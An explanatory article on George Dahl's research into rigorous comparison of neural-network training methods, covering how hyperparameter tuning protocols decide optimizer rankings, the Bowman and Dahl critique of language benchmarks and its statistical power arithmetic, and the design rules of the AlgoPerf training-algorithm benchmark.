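# George Dahl on empirical rigor and measuring progress in machine learning

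## Who is George Dahl, and how can tuning decide which optimizer wins?

George E. Dahl is a machine learning researcher who studies how to train neural networks and how to tell whether one training method is better than another. He earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton and has been a research scientist at Google since 2015, according to Google Research's profile *George Dahl*. Dahl writes on his home page, *George E. Dahl*, that during his doctorate he and his collaborators trained the first successful deep acoustic models for speech recognition, and that he led the team that won a contest to predict molecular activity for the drug company Merck. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a timed contest between training algorithms.

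Dahl and his coauthors have repeatedly argued that a new method often beats an old one in published comparisons because its inventors tuned it harder or ran the old one badly. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021), Nado, Shallue and colleagues, with Dahl as last author, blamed the field's incentives: "we overvalue the novelty of new methods and undervalue establishing strong baselines".

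Training changes a network's parameters step by step to reduce its error. The optimizer is the rule that turns each gradient (the slope of the error with respect to the parameters) into a change of the parameters. A hyperparameter is a setting that the user fixes and the network does not learn, such as the learning rate, which scales each step. To choose hyperparameters, the user draws trial values from a search space, trains a network with each and keeps the best. The tuning protocol defines this procedure, including which hyperparameters to tune, over what space, with how many trials and for what goal. A baseline is an existing method that researchers compare with a new one.

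### Why Adam can do anything momentum can

In October 2019 Dami Choi, Dahl and four colleagues released *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*. They started from the fact that some optimizers contain others as special cases. Shallue, Lee and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, had noted the simplest example in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018), which is that momentum contains stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD moves the parameters a short way against the gradient, which it estimates from a random batch of training examples. Momentum moves them along a decaying sum of past gradients, and a coefficient γ sets how slowly the old ones fade. When γ = 0, momentum is the same as SGD, so anyone who tunes γ over a range that includes zero should never do worse with momentum than with SGD.

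Choi and colleagues made this into a general definition. One optimizer includes another if, for every choice of the other's hyperparameters, it has settings whose updates come as close as one likes to the other's updates at every step. The case that matters most is Adam, which most practitioners use by default. Momentum, with gradient $g_t$, parameters $\theta_t$ and learning rate $\eta$, is

$$u_t = \gamma u_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, u_t .$$

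Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad s_t = \beta_2 s_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2 ,$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha_t\, \frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{s_t/(1-\beta_2^t)}+\epsilon} .$$

Adam does the division separately for each parameter, so it takes relatively larger steps than momentum would for parameters with small gradients. This is why it is called an adaptive method. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and most users leave it at its usual value of $10^{-8}$.

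Now set $\beta_1 = \gamma$. Both averages start at zero, so $m_t$ equals $(1-\gamma)u_t$ at every step: Adam's first average is momentum's sum, rescaled. Next make ε much larger than the square root in the denominator. The denominator is then nearly ε for every parameter, and the adaptation disappears. Suppose the root is 0.001 for one parameter and 0.1 for another. With ε at $10^{-8}$ Adam divides the two by numbers that differ a hundredfold; with ε at 1,000 it divides them by 1,000.001 and 1,000.1, which differ by about a hundredth of one percent. What remains is that the steps have become tiny, and a larger learning rate repairs that. With

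$$\alpha_t = \eta\,\epsilon\,\frac{1-\gamma^t}{1-\gamma}$$

Adam's update becomes $\eta u_t$ multiplied by a factor that tends to 1 as ε grows, which is momentum's update.

It follows that optimally tuned Adam is at least as good as optimally tuned momentum. This holds for error on new data as well as on the training set, because two runs that make the same updates end with the same network. But it holds only if the search space lets ε and the learning rate grow together. A protocol that fixes ε at $10^{-8}$ prevents Adam from reproducing momentum's updates.

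The mathematics here is simple, but it doesn't show whether tuning can find the relevant settings in a practical number of trials. Choi and colleagues tested this on seven workloads, including image classifiers and language models. They gave each optimizer its own search space on each workload, because a learning rate of 0.1 has a quite different effect in SGD than in Adam, and they used between 10 and 100 trials per search. A more general optimizer never did worse than one it includes. The best value of ε varied across ten orders of magnitude.

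Their most striking setting came from ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset. With ε at 9,475, nearly a trillion times the usual value, NAdam, a version of Adam with Yurii Nesterov's modified form of momentum, reached 77.1% accuracy against a published 76.5%. When ε is that large, NAdam barely adapts and is close to plain Nesterov momentum, so the gain is better evidence for tuning than for adaptive methods.

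### Two published rankings

These results contradicted a well-known finding from 2017. Ashia Wilson and colleagues had given each method the same amount of tuning and reported that SGD and momentum beat adaptive methods on held-out data for every model and task they tried, even when the adaptive method fit the training data equally well or better. Many readers took this as a reason to avoid Adam wherever accuracy on new data mattered.

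Choi and colleagues first reproduced the ranking, using a search space like the original one. When they then tuned more of the hyperparameters, the differences between the optimizers vanished. Because they had already reproduced the ranking, differences between the two groups' code can't explain the new result. The result also shows why giving each optimizer the same amount of tuning is a weak guarantee of a fair comparison. Wilson and colleagues gave each one the same number of trials, but more trials don't help if the search space leaves out the good settings.

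The other ranking came from Schneider, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *DeepOBS*, a suite of test problems for optimizers. They tuned the learning rate and left everything else at its default value. Choi and colleagues again recovered the published order and then widened the search space. This time the order changed until it agreed with the inclusion relationships. *DeepOBS* does describe its tuning method as "certainly not an optimal" one, and it asks for equal computational budgets when optimizers have different numbers of hyperparameters. Frank Schneider later became Dahl's main partner in AlgoPerf.

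### Optimizers for large batches

We can't use inclusion to rank two optimizers when neither includes the other as a special case. This is often the case with new optimizers, so someone has to tune them and compare the results. Nado and colleagues tested LARS and LAMB this way, after their inventors had presented them as the way to train with very large batches.

The batch size is the number of examples used to compute each gradient. Larger batches let more processors work at once, so they can shorten training, but many researchers believed they produced worse networks. Shallue and colleagues trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of model, dataset and training algorithm, and found no evidence that larger batches raise error on new data. Differences in tuning and compute budgets could explain much of the disagreement among earlier papers.

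LARS is momentum with an extra step that rescales each layer's update, and LAMB adds the same step to Adam. LARS had become the standard choice for training ResNet-50, an image classifier, in MLPerf, a competition between computer systems. The target is 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet. In the best published run at a batch size of 32,768, LARS reached the target in 2,512 steps, and nobody had matched that with a standard optimizer. Nado and colleagues trained the network with Nesterov momentum for the same number of steps. Over 50 runs, the median accuracy was 75.97%, the same as with LARS, and Nesterov momentum reached the target in 34 of them, compared with 35 for LARS.

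The work behind that tie is more instructive than the tie. They tuned from scratch in a series of searches and read the public LARS code for tricks. One trick, which they call extremely important for both optimizers, was to leave certain parameters out of the penalty on large weights. Another detail was the warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate climbs to its peak. An exponent sets the shape of that climb, and when they changed the exponent and nothing else, the median accuracies were these:

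| Warm-up exponent | Nesterov momentum | LARS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.79% | 75.97% |
| 2 | 75.92% | 75.69% |

A researcher who fixed the exponent at 1 for both optimizers would conclude that only LARS reaches the target. Fixing it at 2 would lead to the opposite conclusion, and few papers would have mentioned the exponent.

The comparison with LAMB used BERT, a language model from 2018. LAMB's inventors had written that Adam could not keep up at batch sizes of 16,384 and above. At 32,768, Nado and colleagues scored 91.58 with Adam on a question-answering test, compared with 91.48 reported for LAMB. Under a schedule that mixed two batch sizes, the scores were 91.04 for Adam and 90.58 for LAMB. Nado's team traced part of the old gap to faults in the publicly released BERT code. Its version of Adam lacked the standard correction for the first steps, and its learning rate jumped when the warm-up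 ended. More than 3,000 copies of that training code on GitHub contained the faulty schedule.

The paper's evidence is stronger for ImageNet than for BERT. On ImageNet, Dahl and his co-authors ran the published LARS code themselves, but for BERT they compared a newly tuned Adam with results reported by LAMB's inventors, so a retuned LAMB might score higher than 91.48. They said more tuning would probably improve either optimizer on ImageNet, and they did not claim that Nesterov momentum was better. They did show that the existing evidence no longer supported the claim that LARS and LAMB were specially suited to large batches. In a further test with a looser limit of 6,000 steps and a simple schedule, most of the optimizers passed the ImageNet target with little tuning. The exception was LAMB, which reached 27.3% accuracy when they applied it to every parameter.

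### What if nobody can afford the tuning?

All of this took far more searching than most users will do. Dahl helped to organise a 2022 workshop on training speed, where the audience answered a poll about their habits. Teague's unofficial minutes, *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022), report that the overwhelming majority used Adam by default and that they tuned ε less often than the learning rate, the batch size or the model itself. Such users probably don't get the best performance Adam can give.

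In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues (2019) made this objection and criticized Choi's paper by name. An optimizer that works well across a wide range of settings can be more useful than one whose best result is slightly better but found only in a narrow range. Sivaprasad and colleagues proposed defining an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its hyperparameters, with the same distribution used for every task. They would then score the optimizer by the best result a user can expect after a given number of random draws from that distribution.

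Sivaprasad and colleagues compared optimizers on nine tasks and found that tuning only Adam's learning rate was the option most likely to win at every budget they tested. With up to 16 trials, it gave better average results on every classification task than tuning Adam's other hyperparameters as well. Averaged over tasks, full tuning narrowed the gap as the budget grew but was still 2 to 3% behind at the largest budget. Variants of SGD started about 20% behind and closed half of that gap. Sivaprasad and colleagues think Choi and colleagues had reached a different result because Choi's team chose search spaces separately for each problem, and so began with knowledge that a newcomer lacks.

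That criticism is fair, because a search space that somebody has already narrowed around good values hides tuning work that the 10 to 100 trials of the final search do not include. But the alternative protocol also omits some. To obtain their hyperparameter distributions, Sivaprasad and colleagues ran wide random searches on the tasks of the *DeepOBS* suite, which also supplied most of their test problems, and kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result. They left this work out of the scores because later users could reuse it. They also drew each hyperparameter independently. This handicaps the fully tuned Adam because, as the algebra above shows, a large ε needs a large learning rate, and independent draws will often pair it with a small one and waste the trial.

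Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Progress Have We Made in Neural Network Training?*, criticized both sides. Random search runs every bad setting to the end, while a person who sees the error explode stops the run within minutes. They asked people to find the best of ten learning rates for SGD, from $10^{-8}$ to 10, and found that Hyperband, a search method that abandons weak trials early, matched human behaviour better than random search did. They also argued that peak performance matters in practice to a company that retrains the same model every week, because it tunes once and keeps the benefit. Under their protocol, none of the seven optimizers tested, which included LARS and LAMB, was a clear winner across tasks. Adaptive methods generally did better on the harder tasks, and Adam remained hard to beat.

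Choi, Dahl and colleagues had partly answered this from the beginning, because they stated the inclusion argument for tuning effort that grows without bound. They also said that realistic budgets are already enough, which is the claim in dispute. Dahl and his co-authors conceded a good deal in their later practical advice. In the *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*, a guide for engineers and researchers, Godbole, Dahl and colleagues warn that optimizers with more hyperparameters may take more effort to tune. They suggest that a project may do well to start with a simple choice, such as Adam with ε and both averaging coefficients fixed, and move to a more general optimizer later. Nado and colleagues also wrote that the goal should be optimizers that work better across many workloads after accounting for the extra tuning. AlgoPerf's rules then included something like Sivaprasad's definition. In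 *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) describe one ruleset that requires entrants to supply a search space that does not depend on the workload.

Despite their titles, both camps agree that a ranking of optimizers means little without its tuning protocol. They differ over which protocol deserves attention, and the answer depends on what the reader wants to know. Sivaprasad and colleagues' protocol is more relevant to someone with 16 trials and an unfamiliar problem. But if the question is whether adaptive methods are inherently worse on new data, as Wilson and colleagues had suggested, Choi's answer stands, because failing to find good settings on a small budget doesn't prove that there are none.

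### Later comparisons

The experiments of 2019 to 2021 used networks that are small by current standards, but their main lesson has held up. In his doctoral thesis, Schneider compared fifteen popular optimizers in roughly 50,000 training runs and found that newer methods did not consistently outperform Adam, though Adam did not dominate either.

The title of the 2021 paper included the claim that traditional optimizers "suffice across batch sizes", which now needs qualifying. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) trained language models on 1.7 billion tokens (pieces of text) with five optimizers, retuning each one at every batch size. SOAP, a recent design, had the lowest loss at batches from 128,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million, Shampoo, from 2018, came first and SOAP third. Both use statistics about whole matrices of parameters, whereas Adam treats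 each parameter separately. Adam was not the best at any batch size. The margins were small, with SOAP's loss at most 0.021 from the leader's, but they remained after equal and extensive tuning. Formulas did not replace the tuning either. Shallue and colleagues had warned in 2018 that popular rules for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size do not hold everywhere. Dang and colleagues tried 216 such rules on the language task for Muon, another new optimizer, and found that the best rule changed with the batch size and was different again for images.

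They also explained why the ranking of optimizers can change with batch size even under perfect tuning. In a simplified model of training, they compared SGD with Newton's method, which rescales each direction by its curvature. Newton's method closes the initial distance to the optimum faster, but it amplifies gradient noise, which is greater with small batches. They proved that, with the ideal learning rate and momentum for both, SGD can win at small batch sizes and Newton's method at large ones. Inclusion can't determine which is better here, because no choice of learning rate and momentum makes Newton's method take the same steps as SGD.

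## What stops a language benchmark from showing progress?

Careful tuning makes a comparison between two methods fairer, but the winner has still only scored higher on one test. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) asked when a higher score means that a language system has really improved. They thought scores on the standard tests of the time no longer showed this. Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, had helped create one of the datasets they criticized.

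GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, was one of those standard tests, and by 2021 systems had approached or passed the human score on all nine. Its successor, SuperGLUE, was meant to be harder. Its organizers asked researchers for datasets in 2019 but had to leave out most of those submitted, because the language model BERT already did as well on them as a majority vote of human annotators. Within two years systems had caught up with humans on the eight remaining tasks. Yet the same kinds of systems failed simple tests of the skills they had supposedly mastered. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) mentions question-answering models that gave wrong answers once someone added a single relevant sentence to the passage. Because scores were already so high, the benchmarks could show almost none of the improvement these systems still needed.

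Bowman and Dahl explain this gap by separating a task from a benchmark. A task is a language skill in a given input and output format, such as answering multiple-choice questions about a text. A benchmark is an attempt to measure that skill with a specific dataset, kind of text and scoring rule. The Cosmos benchmark, for instance, tests multiple-choice question answering on English personal narratives. Nobody can prove in general that a benchmark measures its task, so its designers can only try to make the two correspond more closely.

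### Four criteria

The first criterion is validity, which means that a system that clearly wins on the benchmark should be better at the task. The examples must cover the full range of language in the chosen domain and contain no accidental clues that let a system guess the answer without understanding the text. None of the usual sources of examples guarantees this. Questions that people type into a real product reflect what they think the product can do. Experts tend to write about phenomena that researchers already study, and crowdworkers produce many easy, repetitive cases. Bowman and Dahl suggest combining experts and crowdworkers. Experts can fill the gaps in a crowdsourced dataset or step in during collection, for example by paying workers a bonus for avoiding overused words.

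Benchmarks also need reliable labels. Some wrong labels come from carelessness and some from vague instructions, and redundant labeling and pilot studies can remove most of these. Genuine disagreement is harder to deal with. For example, most Americans would say that "Ed ate a sandwich" does not follow from "Ed ate a burrito", but some regulators have said it does. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 20% of examples across several entailment datasets (which ask whether one sentence follows from another) are significantly ambiguous. A model can learn from the training data which answer annotators usually give, and then outscore individual people who are simply reporting their own judgment. Some "superhuman" scores may reflect only this advantage. Designers can discard the ambiguous examples, accept several answers, or ask the model to predict how annotators will split.

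The third criterion is statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Bowman and Dahl want datasets that are much harder, much larger or both, and they admit that size is expensive. They assume that workers earn $15 an hour and take 45 seconds to label an example and at least a minute to write one. Labeling 500,000 examples ten times each would take 62,500 hours and cost about $940,000. Writing the examples brings their total to over $1 million.

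Finally, a benchmark should favor the less biased of two otherwise equal systems. Benchmarks built from ordinary text often favor the more biased one, because a system can gain accuracy by relying on stereotypes. No single list of harmful biases will suit every place and period. An American researcher could easily overlook caste, for example, which is a recognized ground of discrimination in India. Bowman and Dahl therefore propose separate test sets for particular biases, alongside the main one. SuperGLUE already required a gender-bias test, but most papers left the result out. One remedy they consider is to release only a combined score, so that nobody can report the main result without the bias result.

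### How much test data does a small gain need?

Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% removes 5% of a system's errors, and so does raising it from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl write that a few thousand examples are enough to detect the first improvement, but that detecting the second requires "two orders of magnitude more evaluation data". Whether those estimates are right depends on how often the two systems being compared disagree.

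Suppose both systems answer the same n questions. Let d be the share of questions that only one of them gets right, and δ the true difference in accuracy. Questions on which both are right or both are wrong do nothing to separate them. When δ is small, the measured difference has a standard error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which gives

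$$n \approx \frac{7.84\, d}{\delta^2}.$$

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), which Bowman and Dahl cite for their figures, works through a case with d = 10% and δ = 2 points. Its simulation gives nearly 80% power with 2,000 examples, and the formula gives 1,960 examples.

Going from a 1-point gain to a 0.1-point gain divides δ² by 100, so the required n grows a hundredfold if the disagreement rate d stays the same. But d is unlikely to stay the same. Two systems with error rates of 2% and 1.9% can disagree on at most 3.9% of questions, even if they never make the same mistake. For d to be equal in both cases, the systems with accuracies of 80% and 81% would also have to disagree on no more than 3.9%, which would make them almost the same system. If d instead shrinks in proportion to the error rate, it falls tenfold, and the required n grows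 only tenfold.

Card and colleagues measured how often ten strong models agreed on GLUE tasks and fitted a regression that predicts agreement from accuracy. The regression implies that d is about 12.5% at the lower accuracy and 1.6% at the higher.

| Assumption | d at 80% | Examples needed | d at 98% | Examples needed | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d stays the same | 3.9% | 3,100 | 3.9% | 306,000 | 100 |
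| d falls with the error rate | 12.5% | 9,800 | 1.25% | 98,000 | 10 |
| Regression by Card and colleagues | 12.5% | 9,800 | 1.6% | 125,000 | 13 |

So the paper overstates the factor, probably by seven or eight times, and "a few thousand" looks too low for the first comparison. The practical concern is still valid, because of the nine datasets that Card and colleagues examined, only one had as many as 125,000 test examples. On the three smallest, the average improvement that researchers had claimed was well below what the test set could reliably detect. Small test sets also lead researchers to overestimate the differences they find. In the worked case, with 500 examples instead of 2,000, power drops to about 25%, and the differences that reach significance are on average 1.9 times too large.

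### Why not keep only the examples that models fail?

A popular response to saturated benchmarks was adversarial filtering. Researchers collect candidate examples, run a reference model on them and keep the ones it gets wrong. This makes the test hard, but Bowman and Dahl argue that it ranks systems poorly, because a new model can score higher by making different errors from the reference model rather than fewer errors.

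If a reference model gets 100 of 1,000 candidate examples wrong and a new model gets a different 100 wrong, both are 90% accurate. But on a test made from the reference model's failures, the new model scores 100% and the reference model scores zero. A developer could aim for this result, for example by avoiding all the data used to pretrain the reference model, so that the two models share fewer mistakes. Filtering the examples this way also removes whatever the reference model handles well, so a new model could lose those skills without a drop in its score.

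Filtering for examples that a model gets wrong also collects mislabeled ones. If 30 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels, and a model answers those 30 correctly but fails on 50 correctly labeled ones, the filter keeps 80 examples, more than a third of them mislabeled. Something similar has happened in computer vision, where *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of the ImageNet-Hard benchmark, found that 42 to 48% of the five most accurate models' errors were on images flagged as mislabeled.

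Dynabench is a platform for a live version of this method. Annotators try to write examples that fool a current model, other people check the examples, and the process repeats with stronger models. This process exposed real weaknesses. Models with over 90% accuracy on two older entailment datasets couldn't exceed 50% on the later rounds of an adversarial one. Kiela and colleagues anticipated most of the objections. They recommend using several different models as targets, so that the data depend less on the quirks of one, and testing new systems on every past round as well as on good static test sets. But they concede that they can't account for future models and have "no guarantees" that today's models are a good enough stand-in.

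Testing on old rounds and static sets is a good answer to the problem of lost skills. Using several target models weakens the incentive to make different errors but doesn't remove it, since a new model can still fail where all of them succeed. Testing on static sets also requires static sets that work, which Bowman and Dahl were asking for. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Bowman and Dahl would welcome occasional adversarial competitions in which annotators attack every competing system and compare how hard each one is to fool.

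Machine learning theorist Moritz Hardt and his colleagues later studied mathematically how well such benchmarks work over many rounds. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) credits Bowman and Dahl's discussion as its inspiration. In each round of its model, developers train a classifier with an error of at most ε on the current data. Annotators then find all its mistakes, which go into the data for the next round. After three rounds, a majority vote of the three classifiers has an error of order ε², provided the starting data resemble the target. If ε is 10%, that is around 1%, up to a constant factor. More rounds may not reduce the error further. The paper constructs cases in which it never drops below ε²/8, because later classifiers can fail on examples that earlier ones got right. In simulations with an image dataset and an entailment dataset, the error also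 leveled off above zero. Random labels make things worse. If their share exceeds ε, they come to make up a substantial part of the data.

These results only partly support Bowman and Dahl's doubts. The stalling theorem describes a worst case and concerns systems trained on adversarial data, whereas Bowman and Dahl worried mainly about using such data to rank systems. Shirali and colleagues also found that a more complicated, nested design can reach an error of order ε³.

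### One label or several?

Another result from Hardt's group counts against part of the 2021 paper. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied how to use a fixed number of labels to find the better of two binary classifiers. They proved that, when the number of labels is large enough, it's best to collect only one label per example so that more examples can be labeled.

If each annotator is right 80% of the time, random label errors shrink the expected gap between the classifiers to 60% of its true size. A majority vote of three annotators is right 89.6% of the time and preserves 79% of the gap, 1.32 times as much. But for the same number of labels, voting leaves a third as many examples, which increases the noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. A three-way vote never increases the preserved gap by more than a factor of 1.5, whatever the annotators' accuracy, so labeling more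 examples once each helps more.

Ten labels per example can still be worth the money, because the theorem assumes that unlabeled examples cost almost nothing. On Bowman and Dahl's figures, writing an example takes longer than labeling it. One new example takes 105 seconds with one label and 195 with three, so collecting three labels is a better use of annotators' time if they are right less than about 76% of the time. Dorner and Hardt list further exceptions, such as when someone needs the exact accuracy and not just the ranking, or when label errors favor the worse classifier. They also recommend repeated labels on a small pilot sample, to find out whether the task is clear. When examples are cheap and annotators are reasonably careful, though, their advice is better than collecting redundant labels for every example.

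### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Recent audits have found that benchmark scores make systems look worse than they are, whereas in 2021 scores made them look better. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists check six physics benchmarks. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known collection of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the corrections. Some of that rise comes from the method, because the auditors checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt and removed the flawed ones, leaving in any flawed questions it had passed. Their result on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, depends less on removing questions. They repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped only one, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

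Errors like these can also change rankings. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol came last of three models with 26.5%. The automatic grader had given no credit for correct answers written in a different algebraic form from the key, such as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ instead of $\sqrt{6}P/18$. After the corrections, it came first with 90.2%, but the three models were within 3 points of each other, too close to rank with only 87 questions.

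The labels in Humanity's Last Exam as a whole are unreliable. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 of the exam's 2,500 questions as released. They revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version.

Statistical power is also still a problem, especially where failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight sets of prompts that test whether models produce harmful output. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, none of the eight has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The best, with 2,100 prompts, has a 59% chance, and a two-sided test would need about 4,670 prompts per model to reach 80%. Even large benchmarks can't always distinguish models with similar scores. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalyzed published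 scores for nine older models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant. Developers had published only total scores. Results for each question would have allowed a direct comparison of the models' answers, which usually gives more power.

The audited physics benchmarks test only how well a model solves physics problems, so they don't reward a model for being less biased. Separate bias tests like those Bowman and Dahl proposed can detect bias, but they also need large samples. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 52 biases in language models with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points, and for 17 of them the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

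## What does a fair comparison of training algorithms require?

By 2021 language researchers had shared benchmarks to criticize, but the inventors of a new optimizer usually chose their own workloads, baselines and measure of success. In 2023 Dahl and colleagues explained why such comparisons fail and wrote the rules of the AlgoPerf benchmark to address the causes. AlgoPerf compares whole training algorithms, which include the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the tuning protocol and the method of choosing training examples.

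### When is training finished?

A paper on a new optimizer typically plots error against time for the new method and a baseline. The plot clearly shows which method is faster only if one curve stays below the other, and real curves tend to cross. Dahl and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet twice with Adam, and the runs ended with errors of 24.0% and 24.4%. The lead changed several times, even when they plotted only the best error each run had reached so far. Which run was faster therefore depends on the error rate at which training counts as finished. Averaging the error over the whole run doesn't help much, because early gains improve the average even though they may disappear by the end.

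AlgoPerf therefore sets a target for each workload, on data outside the training set, and measures time-to-target, the wall-clock time a run takes to reach it. Every entry runs on the same hardware, originally a machine with eight Nvidia V100 processors. AlgoPerf measures time rather than training steps, which would be easier to count, because a step can contain any amount of work. SAM, an optimizer that computes an extra gradient to find flatter regions of the loss, took 1.5 to 2 times as long per step as the standard methods. On AlgoPerf's scale from 0 to 1, explained below, it scored 0.73 when Dahl and colleagues counted steps and 0.12 when they measured time. Part of that gap comes from a learning-rate schedule they had planned for a number of steps rather than a time limit.

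They set the targets with four standard optimizers: ordinary momentum, Nesterov momentum, AdamW and NadamW. AdamW is Adam with a modified form of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, and NadamW adds Nesterov momentum to it. Each optimizer got 200 trials per workload, with 75% of the time entrants would later have. The best of those 800 trials was probably lucky as well as good, so they reran its settings with 20 random seeds and used the median result as the target. For ResNet-50, the best trial had an error of 22.53% and the target became 22.57%. Because the target is a median, the same settings miss it in about half of runs unless they get the extra time entrants have.

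The resulting target is demanding but not a record. The original ResNet paper reported 24.7% error in the setup most similar to AlgoPerf's, and a later training recipe reached 20.2% with about 2.7 times AlgoPerf's training budget.

Measuring how much sooner a new algorithm can match a published result is unfair to the older method if the published run was not meant to be fast. Dahl and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with AdamW for 233,333 steps and then for 186,666, with the same hyperparameters and a learning-rate schedule stretched to fit each run. The median errors were 22.6% and 22.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. If the two runs were treated as different algorithms, the second would appear to save 20% of the steps, although only the planned length of the run had changed.

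### Small changes to the model

A fair race on one workload may still say little about the next. Dahl and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, an image classifier, on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. They then changed the stride in its last block, which is the distance a filter moves across the image between readings. These are the test errors:

| Training algorithm | Standard stride | Changed stride |
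|---|---|---|
| Nesterov momentum | 3.76% | 7.26% |
| AdamW | 4.07% | 4.20% |
| Nesterov momentum with warm-up | 3.80% | 3.78% |

The new stride raised the largest curvature of the loss at the start of training from 32 to 1,052. On a simple quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges once the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so a 33-fold rise in curvature makes the largest stable learning rate 33 times smaller. Nesterov momentum became unstable at learning rates that had worked well before. The change barely affected AdamW. A warm-up of 1,000 steps fixed the instability.

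Extra normalization layers had a more drastic effect on a 200-layer ResNet. Nesterov momentum had reached 20.9% error on the standard network, compared with 26.3% for AdamW, but it could not train the altered network at any learning rate in the search. Warm-up wasn't enough this time, but gradient clipping, which limits the size of each gradient, brought the error back to 20.9%. Testing only one of these networks could have favored either optimizer, depending on which network was used.

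AlgoPerf requires one training algorithm to handle many workloads. The first version had eight, covering image classification, speech recognition, translation, medical imaging, advertising clicks and the properties of molecules. Entrants write the code that updates the parameters, selects the data and sets the batch size, but they may not change the model or its loss function. For example, they can adjust the strength of existing regularization (measures against overfitting) but can't add a layer. Their code may treat different types of layers differently, as long as it doesn't recognize a particular workload and load settings saved for it.

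The 2023 rules also included three altered versions of each workload, with changes such as a different activation function. After entrants submitted their final code, the organizers would draw one version at random, and an algorithm that failed on it would lose its credit for the original workload. These variants were hard to design. Dahl and colleagues wanted changes that would force users to retune NadamW, but in many of the variants they tried, its best settings stayed the same.

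The held-out variants had little effect on the rankings in the first competition. When Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated the 2025 results without them, only two entries swapped places. They proposed replacing the six variants with one or two new workloads. Even so, the variants may have discouraged people from submitting algorithms that worked only on the known workloads.

### Tuning belongs to the algorithm

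AdamW is an update rule, and nobody can run it without choosing its hyperparameters. Dahl and colleagues measured how much the choice of search space matters by drawing 100 hyperparameter settings from a broad space and 100 from a narrower space inside it. To simulate a user with 20 trials, they repeatedly drew 20 of the 100 results from each space and kept the best. The narrow space gave better median results on all eight workloads. On ResNet-50, for example, the median error was 23.3% with the narrow space and 24.3% with the broad one.

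With unlimited trials, the broad space could not do worse than the narrow one, but with only 20, most of the trials are wasted. The broad space covers learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.02 and weight decays from 0.000005 to 2, both drawn on a logarithmic scale. Only 39% of its learning rates and 25% of its weight decays fall inside the narrow ranges, so about 10% of draws, or two of the 20 trials, land in the good region. This is before considering the momentum coefficient, which the broad space also varies. Both spaces look reasonable in advance, so a researcher could weaken a baseline this way without intending to.

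Fixing one setting for every workload doesn't solve the problem either. Let $v(w,h)$ be the result of setting $h$ on workload $w$, and $v^*(w)$ the best result among all the sampled settings $H$. Dahl and colleagues calculated

$$\Phi(H) = \min_{h \in H}\, \max_{w} \left|\frac{v(w,h) - v^*(w)}{v^*(w)}\right| .$$

The formula finds the workload where each setting falls furthest short of the best result, then picks the setting whose worst shortfall is smallest. On its worst workload, the chosen setting was 16.9% worse than a tuned one for NadamW, 19.5% for AdamW and over 23% for the two momentum methods. Published defaults can be worse than a compromise chosen this way. *How Far Away Are Truly Hyperparameter-Free Learning Algorithms?* tested methods that set their own learning rate, with the other hyperparameters fixed at default values, and found that the defaults from the literature performed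 poorly on AlgoPerf.

AlgoPerf treats the tuning protocol as part of the entry and offers two sets of rules. External tuning simulates a user with several machines. The entrant supplies one search space for all workloads, or a list of specific settings. Under the 2023 rules, the organizers run 20 trials on each workload, keep the one that reaches the target first, repeat the search five times, and use the median of the five resulting times. Self-tuning simulates a user with one machine. The algorithm gets a single run in each repetition, and any time it spends trying settings counts towards its result. To compensate, the 2023 rules allow it three times as long.

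Scores under external tuning still leave out some of the tuning work. An algorithm that reaches the target quickly in all 20 trials of a search gets the same time as one that does so in a single trial, as long as the second algorithm has such a trial in at least three of the five searches. Twenty trials are also enough for a list that includes a setting picked for each of the eight known workloads. Dahl and colleagues built such lists from their target-setting runs, and AdamW's score rose from 0.60 with a search space to 0.73 with a list.

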